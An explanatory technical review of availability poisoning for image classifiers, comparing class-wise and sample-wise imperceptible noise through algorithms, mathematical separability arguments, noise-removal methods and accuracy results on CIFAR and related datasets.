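# Class-wise and sample-wise noise in availability poisoning

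## Availability poisoning and the two ways of applying noise

Availability poisoning means altering training data so that any model trained on it performs badly on clean data. In image classification, where most of the research has been done, the alteration is noise too faint for people to notice. A poisoned photograph of a ship still looks like a ship and keeps the label "ship", but a neural network trained on thousands of such photographs does poorly on ordinary pictures of ships. Researchers often call the altered images unlearnable examples.

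The noise can be class-wise, where every training image in a class gets the same pattern, or sample-wise, where each image gets its own. A poison's strength, how hard it is to make, and whether it can be detected or removed all seem to depend on this choice, though less clearly than the usual summary suggests.

### Who adds the noise, and to what end

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies data poisoning by the damage it does. Availability poisoning degrades a model on all inputs. Targeted poisoning changes its predictions on a few chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning ties a trigger, such as a small patch in a picture, to a class, so that the model behaves normally unless the input contains the trigger.

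The early targets of availability poisoning were worm detectors and spam filters. Researchers showed that spam stuffed with words from legitimate mail could lead a filter trained on it to block legitimate mail. Most papers on image noise are instead about owners of pictures who want to make them useless to scrapers. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, the starting point for most later work, describe a person who adds noise to a selfie before uploading it. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, describe a social media company that alters its users' photographs before displaying them, to keep the value of the originals to itself. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, add firms that worry about leaks of proprietary datasets, and note that the same tool could be used anti-competitively.

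Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, doubt that owners will use availability poisoning much, partly because the poison has to cover a large share of the training set, perhaps more than half. Owners also can't update an image once it has been released, so the noise has to withstand every removal method invented later.

The terminology is inconsistent. When the goal is to protect data, the noise is a defense and undoing it is an attack. Li and colleagues report that most of the field uses the terms this way, and *DiffUE* (2026) still calls the person who crafts the noise the defender. *APBench* (Qin et al., 2024) instead calls the noise the attack and the countermeasure the defense, even though it judges attacks by how well they safeguard privacy. Fowl and colleagues call the two parties the "poisoner" and the "victim", while *Ungeneralizable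 Examples* (Ye, 2024) calls them the "protector" and the "hacker". The technique also has at least four other names, all listed in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), including "delusive attacks". Two neutral terms avoid most of this confusion. The poisoner is whoever adds the noise, for whatever reason, and the trainer is whoever trains a model on the result and may try to undo the noise.

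The rules are fairly uniform. The poisoner changes the pixels once, before training, leaves the labels alone, and cannot revise the images or interfere with training afterwards. Because the poisoner doesn't know which network the trainer will use, they have to craft the noise on a stand-in, called the surrogate model. The trainer then trains a new model from scratch on the altered images. The measure of success is clean test accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that this model classifies correctly, with lower accuracy indicating a stronger poison.

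How much of the training data the poisoner controls is a less settled assumption. Huang and colleagues formally limit the poisoner to a portion of the data, but they alter every image in their main experiments. Most other papers do the same, and *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) gives the usual rate as 100%. Full poisoning fits a social media company, which controls everything on its site. It fits the person with the selfies only if that person has their own class, as in face recognition, and can poison every photograph a scraper might find.

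### One pattern per image or one per class

Write x for a training image, y for its label and δ for the noise, an array of numbers of the same size as the image. Sample-wise noise turns the i-th image into

x' = x + δ_i

with a separate δ_i for every image in the training set. Class-wise noise turns it into

x' = x + δ_y

so the label alone determines the pattern, and a dataset with K classes needs only K patterns. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs on which researchers run most of these experiments, that means 50,000 patterns for sample-wise noise against 10 for class-wise noise. Each pattern has 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 entries, one for each colour value of each pixel. The poisoner therefore sets about 154 million numbers in the sample-wise case and 30,720 in the class-wise case.

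Class-wise noise is a special case of sample-wise noise in which all the patterns within a class are equal. A poisoner who could search perfectly would therefore never do worse with separate patterns. Nobody can search perfectly, so if class-wise noise does better in an experiment, the result presumably reflects a limitation of the search. There are also intermediate forms between the two. Huang and colleagues made two sets of class-wise patterns and gave each image a pattern from one set or the other at random. They observe that adding more sets eventually produces sample-wise noise.

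Both forms must keep the noise δ within a cap ε on how far any single pixel value may move. This is written ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖_∞ is the largest entry of δ, ignoring its sign. The usual cap is 8/255, which means that on the 0-to-255 scale of digital images, each red, green or blue value may go up or down by at most 8, about 3% of the range. The cap applies to each value separately, so a pattern may use the full 8 everywhere at once. Huang and colleagues took the figure from earlier research that treats changes of this size as imperceptible, though they doubled it to 16/255 for larger pictures. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) still uses 8/255. One-pixel Shortcut, a method that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues include in their tests, has no such bound, so its results are hard to compare with those of other methods.

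The same few datasets turn up again and again:

- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten everyday classes such as bird, ship and truck.
- CIFAR-100 has as many training images of the same size, but 100 classes.
- SVHN consists of small crops of house numbers from street photographs, with the digit as the label.
- The ImageNet subset of Huang and colleagues is the first 100 classes of ImageNet, a collection of over a million high-resolution photographs in 1,000 classes.

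To save time, Huang and colleagues used only a fifth of that subset as the whole training set for the sample-wise runs on ImageNet, so their ImageNet results for the two forms of noise come from training sets of different sizes.

The surrogate is usually ResNet-18, an 18-layer image-recognition network that is small by current standards. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) still uses it. Huang and colleagues also trained VGG-11, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 on the poisoned images to see whether noise crafted on one network works against others.

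### Noise that lowers the error and noise that raises it

What the poisoner would like to solve is a problem with two levels. Let θ stand for the weights of the trainer's model and L for the loss, the measure of error that training pushes down. The poisoner wants to

maximize, over δ, the loss L on clean test images of a model with weights θ(δ),

where θ(δ) minimizes the loss L on the training images with δ added.

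θ(δ) is the result of an entire training run. Fowl and colleagues explain that improving δ by even one step would require unrolling the whole run and backpropagating through it. Poisoners therefore solve an easier problem and hope for the same effect.

Huang and colleagues chose error-minimizing noise, which makes the training loss on an image as low as possible. A network learns from its errors, so if the noise already makes an image trivial to classify, the loss is close to zero and the image has almost no influence on the weights. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) think the noise also works as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is absent from clean test images, and that networks rely on it at the expense of the real content.

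To make error-maximizing noise, the poisoner instead trains a surrogate on clean data, freezes it, and searches for noise that makes it misclassify the image. The result is an adversarial example, which is better known as a way to fool trained models but here serves as training data under its original label. Fowl and colleagues argue that such noise carries features of another class, so training on it resembles training on mislabelled images. In one version, they also fix the wrong class in advance by assigning each class another as its target, such as ostrich for hen. Each hen image still gets its own noise pattern, but all the patterns push the surrogate's prediction towards ostrich.

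Early results on error-maximizing noise conflict. Huang and colleagues took 20 optimization steps per image and found that the sample-wise version did not work as a poison, while Fowl and colleagues took 250 and got a very strong poison. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* attributes the difference to the number of steps. The number of steps may not fully explain it, since Fowl and colleagues also simulated data augmentation, the random shifts and flips that trainers commonly apply, while crafting the noise.

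How far class-wise poisoning differs from a backdoor also depends on the type of noise. A fixed pattern tied to a label looks rather like a trigger, so Huang and colleagues tested whether it works as one. They added a class's pattern to clean test images of other classes and counted how often the model switched to that class. With error-maximizing patterns it did so more than 75% of the time, even when only a fifth of the training data carried the noise. Error-minimizing patterns and plain random noise patterns had to be on at least four fifths of the data to reach a similar rate. Huang and colleagues conclude that their method is different from a backdoor. But poisoners usually alter all of the data, and at that level the patterns apparently do work as triggers. It seems safer to distinguish the two by purpose, since availability poisoning is meant to ruin the clean test accuracy that a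 backdoor leaves intact.

### How one algorithm makes both forms

Huang and colleagues use the same procedure, their Algorithm 1, to craft both class-wise and sample-wise error-minimizing noise. It starts with a randomly initialized surrogate and alternates between training the surrogate a little and adjusting the noise, and both steps reduce the same loss. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Train the surrogate for M steps on images with their current noise, δ_i in the sample-wise case and δ_y in the class-wise case. M is 10 for CIFAR-10, 20 for CIFAR-100 and 100 for ImageNet.
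2. Hold the surrogate still, go through the images and adjust the noise so that the loss falls, clipping the noise to the budget.
3. Measure the surrogate's error rate on the noisy images. If it is below a threshold λ, stop. Otherwise return to step 1.

M is deliberately small. Huang and colleagues say only that the surrogate's training has to be limited for the noise to be effective. Presumably a surrogate trained for longer would already classify the images by their content, leaving little error for the noise to remove.

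The two forms part at the second step. Each adjustment there is a step of projected gradient descent, or PGD:

x'_(t+1) = Π_ε( x'_t − α · sign(∇_x L(f'(x'_t), y)) )

Here f' is the surrogate and t counts the steps. The gradient ∇_x L shows, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would reduce the loss. The formula moves each value by a fixed amount α in the helpful direction, and Π_ε pulls back any value that has strayed outside the budget. Huang and colleagues set α to a tenth of the budget, which is 0.8 on the 0-to-255 scale. (With a plus sign in place of the minus, and a surrogate already trained on clean data, the same formula yields error-maximizing noise.)

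For sample-wise noise, the algorithm takes 20 such steps on each image before it moves to the next. Twenty steps of 0.8 add up to 16, which is enough to move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other, so a single pass can completely rebuild an image's pattern.

For class-wise noise, the algorithm takes one step per image, and the pattern accumulates over the class. Each ship image changes a pixel value in the ship pattern by at most 0.8, so a value reaches the full 8 only if the steps in one direction outnumber those in the other by ten. The changes that remain are those that lower the loss on ships in general. Huang and colleagues say they limit the steps to keep the pattern from overfitting to particular images.

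The commands in the code that Huang and colleagues released show other differences between the two recipes. Sample-wise crafting has to visit the whole training set, because an image that it skips gets no noise. Class-wise crafting uses a fifth of the training set and then applies the patterns to all of it, so four out of five poisoned images carry noise that was crafted without them. On CIFAR-10, each pass takes a million gradient computations for sample-wise noise and 10,000 for class-wise noise. Sample-wise crafting also continues until the surrogate's error rate is below 1%, while class-wise crafting stops at 10%. Any accuracy gap between the two forms in this paper may therefore reflect these differences as well as the sharing of the pattern.

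### The usual summary of the trade-off

Researchers tend to describe the choice between the forms as a trade-off. They see class-wise noise as strong, quick to compute and easy to reuse on new images, but also easy to find and remove because the same pattern recurs throughout a class. They see sample-wise noise as harder to detect, but it takes more compute to make and is easily weakened when a trainer processes the images.

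Parts of this summary go back to Huang and colleagues, who wrote that class-wise noise "may get more easily exposed" and that having to generate noise for each example may make the sample-wise form less practical. When many people contribute the data, Yu and colleagues prefer different noise for different images, because if related images shared the same noise, one leaked image could let a trainer remove it from all of them. However, Huang and colleagues ran no detection test, and the point about leaks is an argument about what a trainer could do. The summary is better treated as separate claims about strength, cost, reuse, detection and removal, since any of them could fail while the others hold.

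## Mathematical arguments: what a shared pattern gives away

Some of the arguments against class-wise noise are mathematical and don't depend on experiments. If every ship in the training set carries the same pattern, the pattern predicts the label "ship" perfectly, and a short algebraic argument shows how easily a model or a trainer can pick it out.

### Sorting by the nearest pattern

The simplest model that could exploit the noise is a linear classifier. For each class, it has a constant and one weight per pixel value. It multiplies the pixel values by the weights, adds the products and the constant, and picks the class with the highest total. A dataset is linearly separable if some choice of weights and constants puts every item in the right class. Clean photographs are far from linearly separable. In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) trained a linear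 network on clean CIFAR-10, and it classified only 46.53% of its training images correctly.

Class-wise noise patterns, taken without the photographs, are always linearly separable. Write ⟨a, b⟩ for the inner product of two arrays, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖a‖² for ⟨a, a⟩, the squared length. Let the score of class k on an input z be

s_k(z) = ⟨δ_k, z⟩ − ½‖δ_k‖²

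This is a linear classifier whose weights are the entries of the pattern δ_k. Expanding the squared distance between z and the pattern gives

‖z − δ_k‖² = ‖z‖² − 2 s_k(z)

Since ‖z‖² is the same for every class, the class with the highest score is the one whose pattern lies nearest to z. If z is itself the pattern δ_y, its distance to δ_y is zero and its distance to every other pattern is positive, so class y wins. Its lead over class k is

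s_y(δ_y) − s_k(δ_y) = ½‖δ_y − δ_k‖²

Class-wise noise is linearly separable as long as no two classes have the same pattern, which is why Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call it trivially linearly separable. The poisoner can optimize the patterns or choose them at random. Random choice rarely produces a duplicate. In Regions-4, one of the noises they test, each class pattern consists of four flat squares with a random sign for each of three colours. That makes 4,096 possible patterns, so the chance that at least two of ten classes share one is about 1%.

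### Adding the photographs back

The trainer only ever sees noise mixed with photographs. For a poisoned image x + δ_y, the lead of the right class over class k becomes

½‖δ_y − δ_k‖² + ⟨δ_y − δ_k, x⟩

The first term always favours the right class. The second depends on how the photograph lines up with the two patterns, and it can favour either class. The result depends on the relative size of the two terms.

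Suppose each pattern has 3,072 entries, one for each pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image, and each entry is +8/255 or −8/255 with equal probability. The squared length of a pattern is then 3,072 × (8/255)² ≈ 3.02. Two such patterns agree on about half of their entries and differ by 16/255 on the rest, so the squared distance between them is about 6.05. The noise gives the right class a lead of half that squared distance, or about 3.02.

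To estimate the photograph's contribution, we first subtract the dataset's mean image, which only changes the constants in the scores. We then assume that pixel values vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about right for CIFAR-10. The second term then averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.25 × √6.05 ≈ 0.62. The right class therefore beats any given rival by about 3.02 on average, or about five standard deviations. If the second term is normally distributed, a rival would score higher about once in two million comparisons. Classifying all 50,000 images takes 450,000 comparisons, nine per image, so there should be hardly any mistakes.

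Noise too small to see on any one pixel decides the total because its contributions all have the same sign. The lead grows in proportion to the number of pixel values, while the spread grows only with its square root. A photograph 224 pixels square has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same noise would give a lead of about 34 standard deviations instead of five.

Zhu and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment on real photographs, whose pixel values are not independent. They added random-sign class patterns of size 8/255 to CIFAR-10 and used the patterns as the classifier's weights, with no training. This classifier got 49,963 of the 50,000 images right. The 37 errors are more than the bell curve predicts. High-contrast pictures may account for some of them. An image made only of pure black and white has twice the assumed spread, which cuts the lead to about 2.5 standard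 deviations. The classifier as they write it also doesn't subtract the mean image.

If each image instead gets its own independent random signs, the noise on image i adds ⟨w, δ_i⟩ to the score of a class with weights w. For any fixed w, this is as likely to be negative as positive regardless of the image's label, so the noise gives no class an advantage. One ship's pattern also can't be used to predict another's. Their inner product averages zero with a standard deviation of about 0.055, whereas a shared pattern would give 3.02. A linear classifier with 3,072 weights and a constant per class can still memorize any labels on up to 3,073 images in general position (roughly, images without exact coincidences among them), but CIFAR-10 has 50,000 images, far more than that guarantee covers.

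When a poisoner optimizes sample-wise noise, the optimization uses the label, so the patterns within a class may end up sharing a component. That component would favor the correct class, just as a shared pattern does. Whether the patterns have such a component must be measured, because it can't be derived algebraically.

### A theorem about the poisoned images

Yu and colleagues had found by experiment that the noise in several poisons is almost linearly separable. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the poisoned images are too, and they base a detector on the result. Their first theorem takes any N images in K classes, with d pixel values between 0 and 1, and adds a class pattern whose entries are independent coin tosses between +ε and −ε. The poisoned dataset is linearly separable with probability at least

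1 − NK(2e^(−dε²/18) + e^(−d/32))

For a fixed ε, this approaches 1 as d grows. The proof uses the class patterns as weights, as in their experiment, and omits the constants, which all the classes would share because the patterns have equal length. Three kinds of inner product then decide where an image goes:

- The image's own pattern with itself, ⟨δ_y, δ_y⟩, is exactly dε².
- A wrong class's pattern with the image's pattern, ⟨δ_k, δ_y⟩, stays below dε²/4, except with probability at most e^(−d/32).
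- Any class's pattern with the clean photograph, ⟨δ_k, x⟩, stays between −dε²/3 and dε²/3, except with probability at most 2e^(−dε²/18).

The last two come from McDiarmid's inequality, which bounds the chance that a quantity is far from its average when it depends on many independent inputs and no single one can change it much. If both hold, the right class scores more than dε² − dε²/3, or eight twelfths of dε², while a wrong class scores less than dε²/4 + dε²/3, or seven twelfths. Adding up the chances of failure over all images and classes gives the bound.

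The second theorem covers patterns made of flat regions with one random sign each. The bound is the same except that the number of regions replaces d.

These guarantees are vacuous at realistic sizes. For CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, dε²/18 is about 0.17 and NK is 500,000, so the lower bound on the probability is about −845,000. The bound rises above zero only at about 253,000 pixel values, which is a colour photograph about 290 pixels square. At that size, 50,000 images in general position are linearly separable under any labels, poisoned or clean, because each image has more than 50,000 pixel values. Separability itself is therefore informative only when there are more images than pixel values. The theorem still adds something for the larger images, since its classifier consists of the patterns themselves and should also work on new images that carry them.

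The bound is loose partly because it has to hold for every possible image, even an entirely white one. On a white CIFAR-10 image, a random pattern's score has a standard deviation of about 1.7, but the proof allows a deviation of only a third of 3.02, or about 1.0.

The region version is even further from practice, as it would need about 253,000 regions, whereas poisoners use four or sixteen. Yet Zhu and colleagues found that a trained linear network correctly classifies 99.87% of CIFAR-10 images with 16-region noise, and 89.06% even when the noise budget is 2/255. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained linear classifiers on images from four class-wise poisons, including Regions-4, and all reached 100% accuracy. Training presumably helps because it can find better weights than the pattern itself. A trained classifier could, for instance, compare pixels on either side of a boundary between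 regions, where the noise changes abruptly and most photographs change little. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how much noise or how many pixels separability requires.

Neither theorem applies to optimized class-wise patterns, because they aren't independent coin tosses, although the nearest-pattern argument still covers the noise alone. Zhu and colleagues report similar properties for sample-wise noise from experiments, without proofs. They also observe that data augmentation easily breaks linear separability. With fine-grained random noise, this happens because shifting a pattern by one pixel, as a random crop does, reduces its inner product with the unshifted pattern from 3.02 to about zero. Large flat regions still mostly overlap after such a shift.

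### What a trainer can recover

A trainer who suspects class-wise noise can look for the pattern by averaging all the images with the same label. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. If a pixel value varies across images in the ship class with a standard deviation of 0.25, its average over all 5,000 has a standard error of 0.25/√5,000 ≈ 0.0035. The shared noise stays at 8/255 ≈ 0.031, about nine times as large. Averaging around 64 images is enough to reduce the variation to the size of the noise. If the noise instead had independent random signs on each image, averaging all 5,000 would shrink it to about 0.0004.

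Averaging the poisoned ship images gives the trainer the sum of the ship pattern and the average clean ship, but the trainer knows neither one separately. An average of thousands of photographs is a soft blur, so fine-grained noise should stand out against it, while large blocks of colour are harder to distinguish from it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues looked at class averages for a poison made of coloured blocks and for One-pixel Shortcut. The blocks and the altered pixel were visible but mixed with image content, and they were clearer in the weights of a trained linear classifier. Removal experiments confirm that subtracting the class average from every image doesn't undo the poisoning. The subtraction also removes the average clean ship, which leaves all the ships shifted by a new class-wise pattern.

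A trainer who has clean ship images from elsewhere could estimate the shared noise more accurately. If 500 of these images come from the same kind of source as the poisoned ones, averaging them gives the clean average to within about 0.011 per pixel value. That should be enough to recover the sign of random-sign noise at more than 99% of pixel values.

One exact original makes all this averaging unnecessary. If the trainer has both a poisoned ship x' and the photograph x it came from, then

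x' − x = δ_ship

apart from any values that hit pure black or pure white. The trainer can subtract the result from every other ship in the dataset, and ten originals, one per class, would clean all of CIFAR-10. With sample-wise noise, the same subtraction gives the pattern on a single picture, which the trainer already has in clean form. Cleaning the whole dataset this way would take all 50,000 originals. This is why Yu and colleagues prefer separate patterns.

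*BridgePure* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes how such leaks could happen. Someone may have collected pictures before the owner began protecting them, or other people may have taken photos at a party. The paper also points out that anyone can feed clean pictures to a public protection tool and get protected versions back. If the tool used class-wise noise, one such query per class would be enough.

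Giving each image its own pattern doesn't protect a dataset from larger leaks, however. Wang and colleagues trained a generative model on pairs of clean and poisoned images to turn the poisoned version into the clean one, then applied it to poisoned images it had not seen. They tested nine poisons on CIFAR-10, several of them sample-wise. With 500 pairs, the equivalent of 1% of the training set, clean test accuracy recovered to 93.3–94.1% for seven of the nine, compared with 94.0% for a model trained on clean data. The other two reached 84% and 87%, and 4,000 pairs brought both to about 93%. These figures are the best of four settings for each poison, so a trainer who couldn't check their results on clean images might do somewhat worse. Still, sample-wise noise seems to increase the number of leaked originals needed from one per class to perhaps a few dozen per class.

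### Whether a deep network will use the pattern

This algebra shows that a linear rule can sort the poisoned images by their noise, but it doesn't prove that a deep network will rely on the pattern. The network could learn to recognize ships instead, or learn both, depending on how training proceeds. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which networks first learned nearly linear functions, which would favour the shortcut. That finding is an observation about training and doesn't follow from separability.

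Linear separability is not enough by itself to make noise an effective poison. Yu and colleagues generated linearly separable noise directly, without a surrogate. When they added it pixel by pixel and trained ResNet-18 with the usual random crops and flips, clean test accuracy stayed high on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The poison worked only after they enlarged each noise value into a patch 8 pixels square, which brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 down to 13.5%. Linear separability isn't necessary either, since Sandoval-Segura and colleagues identify a successful poison, autoregressive noise, that is not linearly separable.

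Separability is also a poor predictor of a poison's strength. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) ranks existing poisons by how well a linear network fits them and by how much damage they do, then measures the agreement between the two rankings, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. The agreement is 0.03 when the network is fitted to the noise alone and 0.28 when it is fitted to the poisoned images, compared with 0.78 when the poisons are ranked by a measure based on mutual information instead. The low figures may partly reflect the fact that many of the poisons are almost fully separable, which leaves little difference to rank.

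There is direct evidence, at least for noise tied to a class, that networks take the shortcut, classifying by the noise and almost ignoring the picture. *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) reports tests of ResNet-18 models trained on four poisons that use one pattern, or one way of generating patterns, per class. The models classified 86% to 100% of new test images correctly when the images carried the noise of their own class, but only 0% to 6% when the same images carried the noise of another class.

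Results for sample-wise noise are more mixed. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, the poisoner crafts a separate pattern for each image, using only a linear classifier as the surrogate. When a deep network trained on the poisoned images was shown clean test images with randomly chosen training patterns added, it predicted the pattern's label 96% of the time. In the same test, a network trained on images with robust error-minimizing noise, which is designed to withstand a trainer's countermeasures, did so only 18% of the time, even though it classified just 20% of the clean training images correctly. Its failure on clean images must therefore have some explanation other than the network learning patterns that determine its prediction even when added to different images.

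## Matched comparisons of accuracy

Experiments are needed to measure how much accuracy a trainer loses to each form of noise, because the mathematical arguments don't establish it. The direct test is to make both forms with the same objective and budget, add each to the same images, and train the same network on each version. Most of this evidence comes from Huang and colleagues and from two later papers by researchers at the University of Maryland.

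### Three kinds of noise, each in both forms

Huang and colleagues first tested random, error-maximizing and error-minimizing noise on CIFAR-10, each in a sample-wise and a class-wise version. They added the noise to every training image, within the usual cap of 8/255. They drew the random noise from the allowed range, once per image or once per class. The sample-wise error-maximizing noise was the 20-step version mentioned earlier. The class-wise version came from a method for universal perturbations, which searches for one pattern that makes a model misclassify many images.

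Sample-wise random and error-maximizing noise did little harm. Later in training, the class-wise versions of both kept the network from learning much that was useful, though a trainer could get around class-wise random noise by stopping early. Only error-minimizing noise worked in both forms, with clean test accuracy below 23% for each.

Random noise gives the cleanest comparison because it isn't optimized, so the class-wise and sample-wise versions differ only in whether images in a class share a pattern. Huang and colleagues show the result as a curve, but later papers give numbers. Fowl and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with random noise, presumably drawn separately for each image, and it reached 90.52% accuracy, compared with 94.56% on clean data. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, gave each class one random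 pattern and got 11.64%, where guessing would score 10%. The training recipes differ somewhat, but hardly enough to explain a gap of almost 80 points.

Class-wise noise can still be weak. In the simplest version that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tried in 2022, every image in a class got the same faint tint, and the final accuracy was 74.79%. Each of the three colour channels could only go up or down, so there were eight possible tints for ten classes and some classes had to share one, which may partly explain why the noise failed. Smooth, low-frequency patterns lowered accuracy further, to between 29% and 49%, but five of the seven they tested were less effective than the sample-wise error-minimizing noise in the same paper.

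### Error-minimizing noise across datasets and networks

Error-minimizing noise works in both forms, so it allows a closer comparison. Huang and colleagues crafted it on ResNet-18 and trained four networks on the poisoned images. When the trained network was also a ResNet-18, clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 19.93% with sample-wise noise and 16.42% with class-wise noise. The gap was much wider on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 14.81% with sample-wise noise and 3.95% with class-wise noise. On SVHN, sample-wise noise lowered accuracy slightly more, to 8.22%, compared with 9.05% for class-wise noise.

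The SVHN result probably means very little. Some digits are more common than others in its test set, so a model that gives the same answer for every image scores between about 6% and 20%, depending on the digit, and both results fall in that range. Once both poisons have reduced a model to guessing, accuracy can't show which is stronger. Differences are easier to detect on CIFAR-100, where guessing scores only 1%. Accuracy there was about fifteen times chance with sample-wise noise and about four times chance with class-wise noise.

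Across the three datasets and four networks, class-wise noise gave the lower accuracy in ten of twelve pairs. The two exceptions were ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on SVHN, where both forms reduced accuracy to chance level. Class-wise noise also seems to transfer better to VGG-11, an older design with a different structure from the surrogate. Moving from ResNet-18 to VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy from 19.93% to 29.00% with sample-wise noise, but only from 16.42% to 16.93% with class-wise noise. On SVHN, VGG-11 reached 35.91% with sample-wise noise and 23.44% with class-wise noise. On CIFAR-100, however, the move to VGG-11 raised accuracy by about three points with both forms.

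On ImageNet, ResNet-18's accuracy was much lower with class-wise noise (2.70%) than with sample-wise noise (12.20%), but the comparison is unfair because the sample-wise runs used a smaller training set. Without any noise, ResNet-18 reached only 60.42% in the sample-wise runs, compared with 76.52% in the class-wise runs.

The other pairs aren't perfectly matched either, because the sample-wise recipe also uses a more thorough search. Search effort therefore can't explain the lead of class-wise noise, unless its lighter search helps by preventing overfitting.

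Huang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 accuracy was 16.42% with a single set of class-wise patterns, 25.41% with a mixture of two sets, and 19.93% with fully sample-wise noise. The mixture is intermediate in variety but was the weakest of the three, so strength did not decline steadily as the noise became more varied. A likely reason is that they crafted the two sets separately, whereas the sample-wise procedure adjusts all the patterns together against one surrogate.

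### Poisoning a single class

A person who protects only their own photographs alters just part of a dataset, unlike a company that alters all of it. To imitate the person's situation, Huang and colleagues added error-minimizing noise to the training images of one CIFAR-10 class, "bird", and left the other nine classes clean. They trained one ResNet-18 on the data with sample-wise noise and another on the data with class-wise noise, then recorded which class each model predicted for every clean test image.

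Both models failed on birds and did well on everything else. With class-wise noise, the model misclassified almost all the test birds. Sample-wise noise had a similar but somewhat weaker effect. The models misclassified birds as cats or deer, for example, but didn't start classifying other animals as birds.

This is what one would expect if the models had learned to identify birds by the noise. The other nine classes carry no noise, so the models would still have to learn what those images look like. They would then assign a clean test bird, which lacks the noise, to whichever class it most resembles, and nothing in a clean frog image would lead them to label it a bird. Huang and colleagues got a similar result when they poisoned several classes at once.

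In a face recognition test, a model was trained on photographs of 10,575 people, with the photographs of 50 of them poisoned. It recognized clean photographs of those 50 people 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. This test doesn't compare class-wise and sample-wise noise, but it is closer to the situation of a person who wants to protect their selfies.

The protection depends on covering the whole class. When Huang and colleagues instead poisoned a random 80% of CIFAR-10, both forms of noise failed. Accuracy was 86.85% with sample-wise noise and 87.23% with class-wise noise, slightly above the 84.30% from training on only the remaining clean 20%.

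### Repeat measurements

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured the same pair again in two later papers. In 2022 they generated new versions of both forms with Huang and colleagues' released code. In 2023 they used the released poisons in a larger comparison that added CIFAR-100 and a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into small squares and relates them to one another. The results below are all clean test accuracies for error-minimizing noise.

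| Source | Dataset | Network | Sample-wise | Class-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 2021 | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 19.93% | 16.42% |
| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, 2022 | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 32.83% | 19.19% |
| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, 2023 | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 24.56% | 14.49% |
| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, 2023 | CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 25.39% | 12.19% |
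| Huang and colleagues, 2021 | CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 14.81% | 3.95% |
| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, 2023 | CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 8.11% | 1.72% |

Class-wise noise gives the lower accuracy in every row, but the size of its lead is much less certain. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the lead is 3.5 points in the first paper, 13.6 in the second and 10.1 in the third. Most of this variation comes from sample-wise noise, whose results span 13 points, compared with 5 for class-wise noise. Comparing results across papers can therefore make the two forms look equally strong, since the weakest class-wise result, 19.19%, is almost the same as the strongest sample-wise one, 19.93%.

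Differences in training settings may explain some of this. Huang and colleagues trained for 60 epochs (passes through the data) with a starting learning rate of 0.025. The 2022 paper used 100 epochs and a learning rate of 0.1, cut to 0.01 halfway through. The 2023 paper used 60 epochs and lowered the learning rate gradually from 0.1. The accuracies were also measured at the end of training, so they can miss differences that appear earlier.

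Chance in training is probably a smaller factor. The table has no error bars, but Fowl and colleagues report a spread of only 0.17 points for ResNet-18 on their own noise. Chance in crafting the noise could matter more. In another test, Huang and colleagues confined class-wise noise to a square patch at a random place in each image. A patch 16 pixels wide lowered accuracy to 19.19%, but a patch 24 pixels wide lowered it only to 26.42%. The larger patch should work at least as well, so two crafting runs may easily differ by several points. The CIFAR-10 gap between the two forms in their main experiment is smaller than that, so it would be weak evidence on its own.

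The 2023 measurements also make it doubtful that optimization explains the strength of class-wise noise on ResNet-18. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that random patterns, one per class, reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 10.03%, compared with 14.49% for optimized patterns. On CIFAR-100 the two were close, at 1.30% and 1.72%. Optimization made a larger difference on the vision transformer. Random class-wise patterns left its accuracy at 29.66%, slightly higher than sample-wise error-minimizing noise did, while optimized class-wise patterns reduced it to 12.19%.

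### A stronger sample-wise poison

Fowl and colleagues showed that sample-wise error-maximizing noise can be effective, although the six-way test had made it look useless. With their 250-step noise and the same budget, ResNet-18 scored 6.25% on clean CIFAR-10 images, less than a third of the 19.85% they list for error-minimizing noise.

A network that had learned nothing would be right about 10% of the time, so this one, with an accuracy below 10%, must have learned something systematically wrong. That fits their comparison of such noise to mislabelled data.

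The 2022 paper co-authored by Fowl helps isolate the effect of the number of steps. Final accuracy was 61.84% with 10 steps per image, 11.59% with 100 and 8.15% with 250. The first two results come from a ResNet-50 surrogate and the third from a ResNet-18, so only the drop from 10 to 100 steps is a clean comparison. Huang and colleagues took 20 steps, which is near the low end of that range. Noise made with few steps is a weak attack. A separately trained ResNet-18 misclassified only 14% of the images with 10-step noise, compared with 84% of those with 100-step noise.

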